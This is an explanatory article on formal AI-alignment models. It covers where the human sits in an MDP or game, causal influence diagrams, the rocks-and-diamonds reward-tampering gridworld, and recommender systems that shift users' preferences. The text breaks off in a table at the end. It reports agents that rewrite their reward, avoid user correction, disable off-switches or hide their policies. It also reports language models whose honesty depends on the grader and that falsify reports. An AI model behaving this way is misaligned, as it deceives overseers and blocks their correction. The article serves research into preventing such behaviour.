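# The human as environment or as co-agent in formal models of AI alignment

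## Where a formal model can put the human

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want. Much of its theory uses formal models, which are short mathematical descriptions of an AI system, the situation it acts in and what counts as success. A designer can treat a chatbot's user as part of the environment, responding to the system with fixed probabilities, or as a second decision-maker who has goals and adapts when the system's behavior changes. The choice affects what the model can predict about the user and whether the system can do better in the model by changing the user's beliefs, tastes or ratings.

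### One agent and everything else

Most of these models come from reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The environment is everything that responds to the agent by fixed rules. At each step the environment is in some state (for a robot vacuum cleaner, the positions of the dirt and the furniture), the agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

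The standard formalism is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it by its states, its actions, a reward function, the probability of starting in each state, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent gets only incomplete or noisy signals about the state and has to infer the rest from what it has observed so far. The part it cannot observe could naturally include a user's intentions.

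*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) lists the assumptions a designer makes by using an MDP: time comes in steps, the agent chooses its actions freely, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the transition probabilities stay the same over time. The last of these, stationarity, is a safe assumption about objects like furniture but a strong one about a person, unless the state includes whatever makes the person change.

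Standard reinforcement learning has a single agent and treats everyone else as part of the environment. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, called this a "solipsistic view" and proposed a wider model. A Markov game has several players, each with its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on what all of them do.

Littman also showed how the narrow view can fail, using a toy version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. A standard single-agent learner trained against an opponent that moved at random, and won 99.4% of its games against it. Littman then froze the learner's policy and trained a new opponent to beat it. The learner never scored again. A second learner, which trained against the same random mover but planned for the worst opponent it could face, still won 35% of its games against a challenger trained to beat it.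 Part of this gap is specific to the game, because the single-agent learner could only learn predictable policies and any predictable attack on that grid has a perfect defence. Most users are also not trying to beat their software. Even so, the first learner's picture of its opponent was accurate only until the opponent started to learn.

### Four places for a person

The simplest way to model a user who receives suggestions from an assistant is to put her in the transition rules, so that she accepts each suggestion with some probability. *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets up the training of language-model agents this way, as a POMDP whose state combines the state of the software tools, the state of the user and the original request. Tool calls have deterministic results, while the user's replies are random. To finish a task, the agent may have to negotiate with the user and "even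 persuade" her, which is mathematically no different from operating a tool, since both are ways to reach a rewarded state.

The users in this work are simulated, and Cai and colleagues argue that keeping the simulation fixed limits training. In their method, a second AI system rewrites the simulated user, along with the rewards and training settings, while the agent learns. This raised successful task completion on one benchmark by up to 36.7% over the best earlier method. The simulated user therefore changes, but only because an outside process edits it to improve the agent's training.

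A person can also be part of the reward process, which is everything that produces the agent's reward, including code, sensors and people. In reward modelling, people rate what the agent does, and a learned function (the reward model) predicts their ratings and rewards the agent accordingly. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, write the reward at step i as M(Sᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁), where M is the reward model, Sᵢ is the current state and D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁ are the feedback so far. The feedback depends on what the agent has done and on the person's preferences, which affect the agent only through the ratings.

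In debate, a human judges an argument between two AI systems, and the system that convinces her gets the reward. Her verdict is itself the payoff, with no learned function in between. Everitt and colleagues draw debate as a causal graph with marked nodes for decisions and payoffs. Only the AI systems have nodes of either kind, so the human is not a player in the game.

Finally, the human can be a player with a policy. In an assistance game, for instance, the human and the AI share one reward function that only the human knows. Her actions change the state and give the AI evidence about what she wants.

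A human modelled as a player can still have a small role, though. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) models technical support as a game between an agent and a phone user. The agent can enable roaming on the user's line, but only the user can turn off airplane mode. Success rates dropped by around 20% when language models had to talk a user through a fix instead of controlling everything themselves, so giving the user her own actions does change the task. But another language model plays the user, following a script without having to work out any solutions. There is one reward for the whole task, and the benchmark scores only the agent.

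Where to put the human is partly up to the modeller. Some researchers have proposed settling the matter by experiment. For example, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects.

### Accepting or declining a suggestion

Suppose the user gains 1 from accepting a good suggestion, loses 3 from accepting a bad one, and gets 0 if she declines. If a share g of the suggestions is good, accepting is worth g − 3(1 − g), or 4g − 3, on average, so she should accept when g is above 75% and decline when it is below. For example, accepting gains her an average of 0.6 per suggestion when 90% are good and loses her 0.6 when 60% are good.

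Suppose a designer watches the human while 90% of the suggestions are good. The human accepts every suggestion, so the designer writes a 100% acceptance rate into the transition rules. If the share of good suggestions later falls to 60%, the fixed rate still predicts that the human will accept everything, whereas a player who notices the change starts to decline suggestions.

How the designer models the user affects what the assistant learns to do. Suppose the assistant receives a reward of 1 for each accepted suggestion, and keeping 90% of its suggestions good requires checking each one, which reduces the reward by 0.2. If the designer's model assumes that the user always accepts, the assistant receives 0.8 per suggestion with checking and 1 without, so an assistant that optimises in that model will stop checking.

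With the user as a player, the payoffs for a single suggestion look like this (the assistant's first, then hers):

| | She accepts | She declines |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant checks | 0.8, 0.6 | −0.2, 0 |
| Assistant does not check | 1, −0.6 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the policy that does best against a given policy of the other player. Her best response is to accept if the assistant checks and to decline if it doesn't. The assistant's best response is not to check, whatever she does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. The only one here is the bottom right cell, where both get nothing, even though both would do better in the top left.

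Repetition helps them. Suppose the assistant makes ten suggestions, and she accepts each one until three unchecked ones have gone by, then stops for good. Checking every time now earns the assistant 8, and never checking earns it 3. Its best response is to check the first seven and skip the last three, which earns 8.6, because by then her reaction comes too late to matter. This depends on her being able to tell a bad suggestion from a good one, at least afterwards. If she can't, or if the assistant can easily make bad ones look good, it again does better by not checking.

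### How far the contrast goes

An environment can contain a user who adapts. Albrecht and colleagues describe what happens when each player in a game learns as if it were alone. The other players' policies become part of its transition function, which seems to drift over time because those policies are changing. A designer who knows how they change can remove the drift by enlarging the state. In the example, the designer only needs to add a counter for the unchecked suggestions so far and a rule that the user accepts while the counter is below three. The result is an ordinary one-agent model, and an assistant that optimises in it will find the same plan and get the same 8.6. A designer can put any human policy they can write down into the environment this way, including one that learns.

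In the one-agent model, the designer fixes the user's rule of response, whereas in the game, the designer fixes what she gains and loses and derives her response from that. Suppose the assistant moves from restaurants to medicines, and she now loses 10 from each bad suggestion. Even if 90% of suggestions are good, accepting is worth −0.1 on average, so the game predicts that she declines once she knows the odds. The counter rule predicts that she goes on accepting, until someone collects new data. The game's prediction is better only if she really does weigh the odds. For a user who clicks "accept" out of habit, the rule from the data may well predict better.

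The two models also differ in what they optimise. The one-agent model leaves out her gains and losses unless the designer includes them in the assistant's reward. An assistant that predicted her behaviour perfectly would still have reason to make her slower to notice, if that reduced its reward less than checking would. A game includes her payoffs, but the AI's payoff need not rise with hers. In Littman's soccer game one player's gain is the other's loss, while in an assistance game both receive the same payoff.

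Game theorists had a version of this argument in 1982. Kadane and Larkey, in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), took a subjective view of probability, in which a player assigns probabilities to the other players' moves as to any other uncertain event. On this view, many standard distinctions, such as that between zero-sum and other games, seem unimportant. Harsanyi replied, in a comment on their paper (1982), that dropping the usual solution concepts discards the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. Harsanyi looks right in the medicine case, since the designer has only the human's payoffs to go on. With the habitual clicker there is less information to discard, although Harsanyi thought the theory could still help form reasonable expectations about players who are not fully rational.

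### Manipulation, reward tampering and feedback corruption

Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs, preferences or choices that serves the AI's objective and that the person would not endorse. For example, a recommender system that maximises viewing time might nudge people into starting a very long video series, which they then keep watching because they have already put hours into it (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*). Carroll and colleagues find no agreed definition of manipulation, and sort the existing ones by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Formal models handle incentives best, because a designer can check whether changing the person would raise the reward. However, a system with an incentive to manipulate may never act on it if it has too little data or training.

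Reward tampering occurs when an agent inappropriately influences its reward process instead of doing the intended task. In their paper on the subject, Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes", which would be tampering if the intended task was to serve useful content. They don't count gaming a reward function as tampering. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of rubbish it collects might tip out the bin to collect it all again. This is gaming because the reward function still works as written, whereas altering the counter would be tampering.

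Feedback corruption is any process that makes a person's feedback a worse guide to what they want. It may be caused by the AI, by things the person cannot see, or by the person's own incentives. A customer who gives a support chat five stars, then learns a week later that the refund never came, has given corrupted feedback even though no one interfered. *REALab* (Kumar et al., 2020) formalises this with a corruption function, which takes the true feedback, the behaviour being evaluated and the next state, and returns the feedback the agent receives. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato et al., 2020) notes that standard learning algorithms treat this output as the reward.

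The "likes" case can be all three at once, if users would object to having their moods influenced and their likes stop tracking what is useful to them. The refund case is only the last. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), lists more sources of this kind, including human actions that the AI misreads and people who systematically choose badly in some situations. The source of the corruption makes no difference in the paper's basic model, but it matters a great deal when looking for a remedy. A design that stops the agent from influencing its ratings doesn't correct the rating of a customer who rated the chat a week too early.

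## A gridworld agent that can change its own reward

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues look for ways to build an agent that has no reason to influence its reward process. Their test case is a small grid in which a robot pushes rocks and diamonds. A user can correct the robot's goal, but the robot can also change it. They work out theoretically how an optimal agent of each design would behave there. Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, which shows what an agent controls, knows and tries to maximise.

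### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram, or CID, has three kinds of node. Squares are decisions, diamonds are quantities that a decision-maker tries to maximise (utility nodes), and circles are everything else that can vary (chance nodes). A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision, called an information link, means that the decision-maker knows the value of the node where the arrow starts when choosing.

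*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a fitness app that recommends how many calories to eat. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the utility. Her physical activity also affects her fitness, but the app can't observe it, so the only information link comes from her tracker's step count. No arrow runs from the recommendation to her activity, so the app can't make her fitter by changing how much she moves.

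Now suppose that eating too little leaves her too tired to exercise. The designer has to add an arrow from the recommendation to her activity, which creates a route from the decision through her activity to her fitness. An app that plans well might now recommend more food so that she exercises.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn this into a general rule for diagrams with one decision. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its influence on X is a means to more utility. To define this exactly, they imagine a decision that affects X while everything else stays as it is under the agent's best policy. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy,

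E[U(X′) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where o is what the agent observes, U is its total utility, and U(X′) is the utility it would get if X alone responded to the imagined decision. They prove that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

"Permits" means that at least one set of probabilities and payoffs that fits the arrows would create the incentive. If there is no path, no numbers could create it. If there is a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers, because an arrow only means that one thing may depend on another. For example, if a user goes for the same run every morning whatever she eats, the app can gain nothing through her activity, even with the arrow in place. A designer can therefore use a diagram to rule out an incentive, but not to prove that one is present.

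The method also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it leaves out influence that is only a side effect. If the recommendations put the user in a bad mood, this wouldn't count unless her mood affected her fitness. The designer has to draw the right arrows, and one who forgets the arrow from food to activity will wrongly conclude that the app has no incentive to influence how much the user moves. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, acknowledges further objections from Armstrong and Gorman.

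### Rocks, diamonds and a user who is a tile

The robot in Everitt and colleagues' grid pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and doesn't want rocks there. At each time step the robot receives

reward = (diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area)

The grid has a tile for each of the two parameters. Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and changes sign when the robot steps on its tile. At the start the parameters are the wrong way round, so the robot earns 1 for each rock and loses 1 for each diamond. The user is also a tile, and stepping on it sets the parameters to the values she intends, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

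The person in this model could hardly be simpler. She has one fixed response, and she makes it only if the robot comes to her. She can't walk over when she sees rocks piling up.

Θₜ denotes the reward parameters in force at time t, Θ* the parameters the user intends, and Sₜ the state of the grid. The robot's observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), and the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ*). A standard reinforcement learner maximises the sum of observed rewards. The diagram then has two paths from its first action, A₁, to its next reward, R₂. The robot can affect R₂ by moving things around the grid (A₁ → S₂ → R₂) or by changing the reward parameters (A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂).

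Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the goal area has room for all three. If the robot lets the user correct it and then pushes in the diamond, it gets a reward of 1 per step from then on. If it walks around her and pushes in the rocks, it gets 2. If it also steps once on the diamond parameter, both parameters are +1 and it can push in everything, for 3 per step. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal standard agent will set both parameters to +1 and collect everything. The user values that result at 1 − 2 = −1 per step.

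In an ordinary MDP, the parameter tiles are like any other tiles, and stepping on one is a good move. It counts as tampering only because the designer has labelled those tiles as the reward function and assumed that the robot will leave them alone and won't walk around the user. Two designers who disagreed about the labels could therefore disagree about whether the same behavior was tampering.

### Judging the future by today's goal

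Schmidhuber ran into this problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, and suggested that an agent should judge its plans by the reward function it has now. At time k, such an agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

where m is the last time step. The only difference from the standard objective is that the current parameters, Θₖ, replace the future ones. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, with RF short for reward function. A robot that now loses points for diamonds gains nothing by flipping the diamond parameter, because its plan still counts each diamond as −1.

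The robot's goal can still change, for example if the user corrects it. The robot may then undo its own work by clearing rocks out of the goal area to make room for diamonds. How it handles goal changes depends on whether it takes them into account when planning.

An agent that anticipates its own changes of goal treats its later self as a different decision-maker, and the diagram gives each time step its own agent. In the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, R₃ is the reward at step three, calculated with the first agent's parameters. The first agent keeps Θ₂ unchanged so that the second agent works towards the same goal. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that AI systems in general would try to preserve their goals for this reason. In the grid, the robot avoids the parameter tiles, so it no longer rewrites its reward function, but it also avoids the user, which prevents her from rewriting it. It gathers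 rocks, and with two in the goal area the user gets −2 per step, which is even worse than with the standard agent.

An agent can also ignore such changes. It plans as if it will make every later choice with its current goal. It has no reason to protect the parameters, because their future values don't affect any reward it counts. In the grid, it sets out to gather rocks, passes over the user's tile on the way, and gathers diamonds from then on. This is what she wanted, but it happens only because she stands in the agent's path. The agent has no reason to seek a correction either, so if the rocks and the goal area were both on its side of the grid, it could spend the whole episode gathering rocks without meeting her.

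Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Designers might make this choice without realising it, because it can depend on the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues' *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* summarises work on agents that a user can interrupt. Agents trained with Q-learning, a common algorithm that updates as if the agent will take its best action next, did not try to disable their off-switch. Agents trained with a version of SARSA, a similar algorithm that learns from the actions that actually follow, did try. Black-box methods, such as evolutionary search, produced agents that tried both to disable the switch and to hide what policy they were following.

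### Three arrows that have to be missing

The results for current-RF agents rely on three assumptions, each of which says that a certain kind of arrow is missing from the diagram.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if people can read the function and react to it. For example, a warehouse manager might inspect robots' reward functions and admit only the robots that look cooperative. A robot that must get in to achieve its goal would then have a reason to change its reward function.

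The reward function must also be uninformative, meaning that its parameters don't help the agent predict what happens next once it knows the current state and its own action. This condition can fail if the user's reaction to a change reveals something the agent didn't know. For example, she might respond to a wrong setting by walking to where she keeps the diamonds. An agent that anticipates changes to its own goal might then choose a wrong setting just to see where she goes. An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to do this, because it plans as if it will never see the new parameters.

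Finally, rewards must be state-based, meaning that the reward for a time step depends on the state of the world at that step and not on the reward parameters at that step. Suppose a designer tries to encourage obedience by adding a bonus for every step on which the robot's parameters match the user's latest instructions. The parameters now directly affect the robot's reward, so it has a reason to control them and to stop the user from issuing new instructions.

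A user modeled as a tile satisfies the first two assumptions, because she never looks at the parameters and always responds in the same way. A real user who checks the parameters and acts on what she finds breaks the first assumption and may well break the second. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions often won't hold fully, and suggest judging case by case how much this matters.

### Learning what the user wants

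Current-RF agents take their reward function as given. The alternative is to design an agent that has to learn its reward function, but whose actions can't affect what it should expect to learn. Everitt and colleagues describe two such designs, which they call uninfluenceable.

A direct learner tries to maximise the intended reward, R(Sₜ; Θ*). It can't observe Θ*, so it starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as the user provides data. Assistance games work like this, with the human's actions as the data. The learner can't change Θ*. It can affect the data, but the data affects rewards only through the learner's own later actions, as in D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, where D₂ is the data at step two. Under assumptions like the three above, the learner's only reason to influence the data is therefore to make it more informative.

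If the robot knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy, it will visit her as soon as possible, learn that she wants diamonds, and gather them. If the grid also contained an unreliable source of corrections, the robot would ignore it. So the direct learner has a reason to seek the user out, which no current-RF agent has. That incentive could go too far, though. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about her preferences.

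The weak point is how the robot interprets the user's behavior. It needs to know how likely each piece of data is under each possible goal, which Everitt and colleagues write as P(Dₜ₊₁ | Θ*, Sₜ, Aₜ). This is a human model, an assumption about how a person's behavior depends on her goals and situation. In this formal setup, the robot never observes Θ*, so it can't learn the human model by checking it against cases where it knows what the user wanted. The designer has to supply it. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested in 2016 assuming that the user is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses better options more often than worse ones and makes fewer errors as the difference in value grows.

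Such a model describes a person pursuing her goal, but not data that the robot has corrupted. Suppose the user has one button for rocks and one for diamonds, and the designer assumes that she presses the right one 90% of the time. The robot starts out treating both goals as equally likely. Then it backs into the panel and jams it, so the panel keeps sending "rocks". These signals carry no information about what she wants, but the robot interprets them as her button presses. After two of them, the odds are 81 to 1 and the robot is about 99% sure that she wants rocks. It also had no reason to be careful near the panel, because in its model a collision doesn't affect the signals.

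The direct learner can't tamper with Θ*, but it acts on its estimate of Θ*, and that estimate is unprotected if its model of the human is wrong. The robot will also ignore a real correction if the model wrongly implies that the correction is uninformative.

The second design doesn't require the designer to specify how the user's behavior depends on her goals. A counterfactual agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and maximises R(Sₜ; Θ′ₜ), where Θ′ₜ is the prediction. In the grid, the harmless policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how she updates the parameters can predict that it would have ended up with a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Changing the actual parameters wouldn't change what would have happened under the harmless policy, so the agent could gain only information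 by doing so. The agent only has to predict how the user would update the reward function, and it can learn this from experience if she responds in the same way in the real and hypothetical cases.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* describes the same device for a question-answering system. If a trusted system is rewarded for accurate stock predictions, it could predict that a company will collapse and thereby cause the collapse. One remedy is to reward it for how accurate its prediction would have been if no one had read it.

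However, a counterfactual agent may ignore corrections that its own behavior prompted. Suppose the robot blocks a doorway with a rock, and the user responds by adding a penalty for blocked doorways. If the robot had stayed at her side, the doorway would have been clear and she wouldn't have added the penalty, so the robot disregards it. People usually correct a machine because of something it just did, so this seems like a serious drawback.

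The table below compares the designs when there are two rocks, one diamond and enough room in the goal area. The last column gives the intended reward per step once everything is in place.

| Agent | Reward it maximises | What the best version does | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | R(Sₜ; Θₜ) | Sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything | −1 |
| Current-RF, anticipates changes | R(Sₜ; Θₖ) | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | −2 |
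| Current-RF, ignores changes | R(Sₜ; Θₖ) | Passes the user and gathers diamonds | 1 |
| Direct learner | R(Sₜ; Θ*), on average over its beliefs | Visits the user early and gathers diamonds | 1 |
| Counterfactual | R(Sₜ; Θ′ₜ) | Gathers diamonds | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues also suggest a combination in which the agent learns what the user wants but ignores future changes to its own learning process. If the learning starts to go wrong, the user can replace it with a fixed reward function, and the agent has no reason to stop her. This looks like the most attractive option because the designer doesn't have to get the human model right the first time, although it still relies on the user noticing that something is wrong.

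### False inputs

A robot can also feed its reward function false information without changing the function itself. In a second version of the grid, the robot and its reward function observe only four tiles near the robot, and the reward depends on how many diamonds are visible in the goal area. Stepping on a certain tile adds a fake diamond to the view, as if the robot had taped a picture to its camera lens. The most rewarding plan is to cover all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then go to the goal area. Current-RF optimisation doesn't prevent this, because it protects the reward function but not its inputs.

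The robot's one reason not to cover the camera is that it also needs the camera to find its way around. If the reward function had a separate camera, the robot could cover that one and still find its way around. A person who rates an agent's work from screenshots is like a separate camera, because the agent can make the screenshots misleading and still know what it has done.

One remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. A designer could then reward the robot only if it takes one step up, goes right and stops. This rules out fakes, but a designer who already knows the right moves could program them directly.

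In 2012, Hibbard proposed a more practical remedy of basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. The robot can predict that the fake diamonds will disappear when its lens clears, so it has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are. A reward based on those beliefs gives it nothing for the fakes. This only works if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Suppose the robot stores its beliefs as pairs of numbers, and (0.9, 0.1) means a tile probably has a diamond. If further training reverses the order, the same reward function will favor the opposite behavior. The agent then faces the familiar choice between protecting its present way of representing the world and ignoring future changes to it. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether designers can make agents' beliefs transparent enough.

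### Whether trained systems pursue reward

These results are all about agents that maximize something, but a trained system may not maximize anything. Training makes behavior that led to high reward more common, and may produce a system that behaves this way without representing reward at all. In the paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction", because a system usually receives no reward after training, but they think it is still useful for predicting what the system will do.

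Training can teach a model to inflate its own reward if doing so is easy enough. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), two small language models graded their own answers, and the grade served as the reward. When the task was to write one-sentence summaries, the grades one model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave itself rose to about 0.95, while the quality of its summaries on an external measure stayed at about 0.05. When the external measure set the reward instead, both were about 0.20. In a third condition, the models graded themselves but the external measure still set the reward. They still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grade was the reward.

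This doesn't show that the models were trying to get a high grade. If a model sometimes gives itself full marks and gets more reward each time, training will push it towards always doing so, even if the model doesn't represent what the marks are for.

Behavior in gridworlds is ambiguous in a similar way. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put four language models into text versions of nine older safety gridworlds without telling them the goal or how the rewards worked. In one gridworld, the agent can make tomatoes look watered without watering them. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward but only 3.41 on a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In another, the hidden score measures whether the agent resists interruption. A version of Qwen3 scored about as high as possible, but its reasoning showed that it had walked into the interruption tile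 because it mistook the tile for an item to collect.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early test of actual reward tampering in language models, Denison and colleagues trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, which they had never been trained to do. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this happened less than 1% of the time, but neither retraining on honest behavior nor training for harmlessness eliminated it. The same assessment points out that the series of environments was artificial and that such conditions may not arise naturally.

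A system can also leave its reward process alone and aim at whatever it believes will score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. In one of their examples, a model is asked for a random odd number, alongside stray text suggesting that a grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards even ones, and it answers 4. Most cases are harder to spot, because a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that is trying to help as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

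Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how their behavior changed. They didn't want to state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may suspect a test. Instead, they took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of made-up documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. In the other set, the preferences were swapped. If f is a feature of the code, such as single rather than double quotation marks, the measure is

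grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party doesn't) − (rate of f when it is the other way round)

The two parties have to disagree for this to work. In early trials, each set of documents described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their responses to conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little.

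*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* then tests the method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, as reported in the full paper.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
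| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late model was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. After seeing them, it mostly kept the promise when it believed that the grader valued honesty. Its honesty therefore depended on the grader, though the result would look like good news in an ordinary safety test. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

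The method also identified models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one coding feature, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The method worked less well on a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The evidence for a rise was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. Later models might have absorbed the documents better, although Højmark and colleagues checked for this and found it didn't explain the trend. Pursuit of reward for its own sake is only one possible reading of the results, since a model might also please its grader to protect some other goal, and the measure can't distinguish the two.

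Newer models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found that the model internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit from harder ones, and that this distinction grew during training. When the researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell.

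If a model seeks reward, more training of the same kind may not correct it. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the same reward as a model that tries to do what the user wants, so training does not favor either one. The grader in these experiments was a program, but the same argument applies when people give the scores.

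## A recommender system whose users' preferences change

The user's preferences in the rocks-and-diamonds grid never change, so her intended parameters, Θ*, give a fixed standard for judging every robot. A recommender system (software that picks videos, posts or products for each user) often has no such standard, because what people watch affects what they like. Someone who sees a lot of conspiracy videos may come to believe them and want more.

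Russell warned in 2019 that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering when a recommender system does it. In 2022, Carroll and others proposed that designers estimate the preference shifts a recommender would cause and penalise them. They tried this on simulated users, inferring preferences from past behaviour on the assumption that users are Boltzmann-rational. Most of the early work aimed to remove any incentive to influence users. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues ask what a system should maximise when some influence is welcome, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

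### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their model is the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It adds a set Θ of cognitive states to an ordinary MDP. A cognitive state θ covers everything about a person that affects how they evaluate what the system does, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can be good according to one and bad according to another. Every θ is a state the person could really be in, and nothing in the model says which one is right.

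The person is still part of the environment, and evaluates what happens without making any choices.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original self. The two versions of Bob value the actions like this:

| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
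| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Altered Bob | 100 | −100 |

These values also cover times when he is in the other state. Original Bob doesn't want the content even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and altered Bob wants it even if he stops being one.

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Over H steps, always showing the content earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and never showing it earns 10H.

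| Steps | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Each step of delay earns a reward of 10 instead of the 100 an altered Bob would have given, and stopping early loses even more. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best plan is therefore to start at once and never stop. Ten steps of this plan are worth −1,000 by the original Bob's values.

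Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do roughly the same thing. Their reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The system only has to learn that some recommendations lead to more clicks later, so the designer doesn't need to write anything about preferences into it.

A defender of real-time reward might say that Bob's −100 is too small. If he objects to permanently becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should object more the longer the change would last. Over ten steps, he would have to rate the first exposure below −800 for the system to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues reply that he would then be choosing his rating as a best response to altered Bob's ratings. Altered Bob could respond by raising his own ratings, and the two would keep escalating forever.

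### Scoring everything by the starting preferences

The obvious alternative is to maximise initial reward, which scores every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. If he starts as his original self, the system earns 10 per step by doing nothing and loses 100 by showing him the content, so it does not show it.

If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, however, the system gets a reward of 100 per step by keeping him that way. In this model, he would return to his original self as soon as the system stopped. If he slipped back by chance and no longer wanted the content, the optimal policy would still be to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, since the altered Bob will say he wants things to stay as they are.

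Reward modelling can have this effect if the designer learns a user's reward function once and then trains the system on it. For example, when a user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot trained on his preferences may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Maximising initial reward doesn't always preserve the initial preferences, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry. He comes to hate it, and his reward under his new preferences is −10 per step, but the assistant keeps him at it because his earlier self would have approved.

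### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts. The table shows what each does when the horizon is at least three steps. Bob starts as his original self unless otherwise noted.

| Objective | What it maximises | What happens to Bob | Main flaw |
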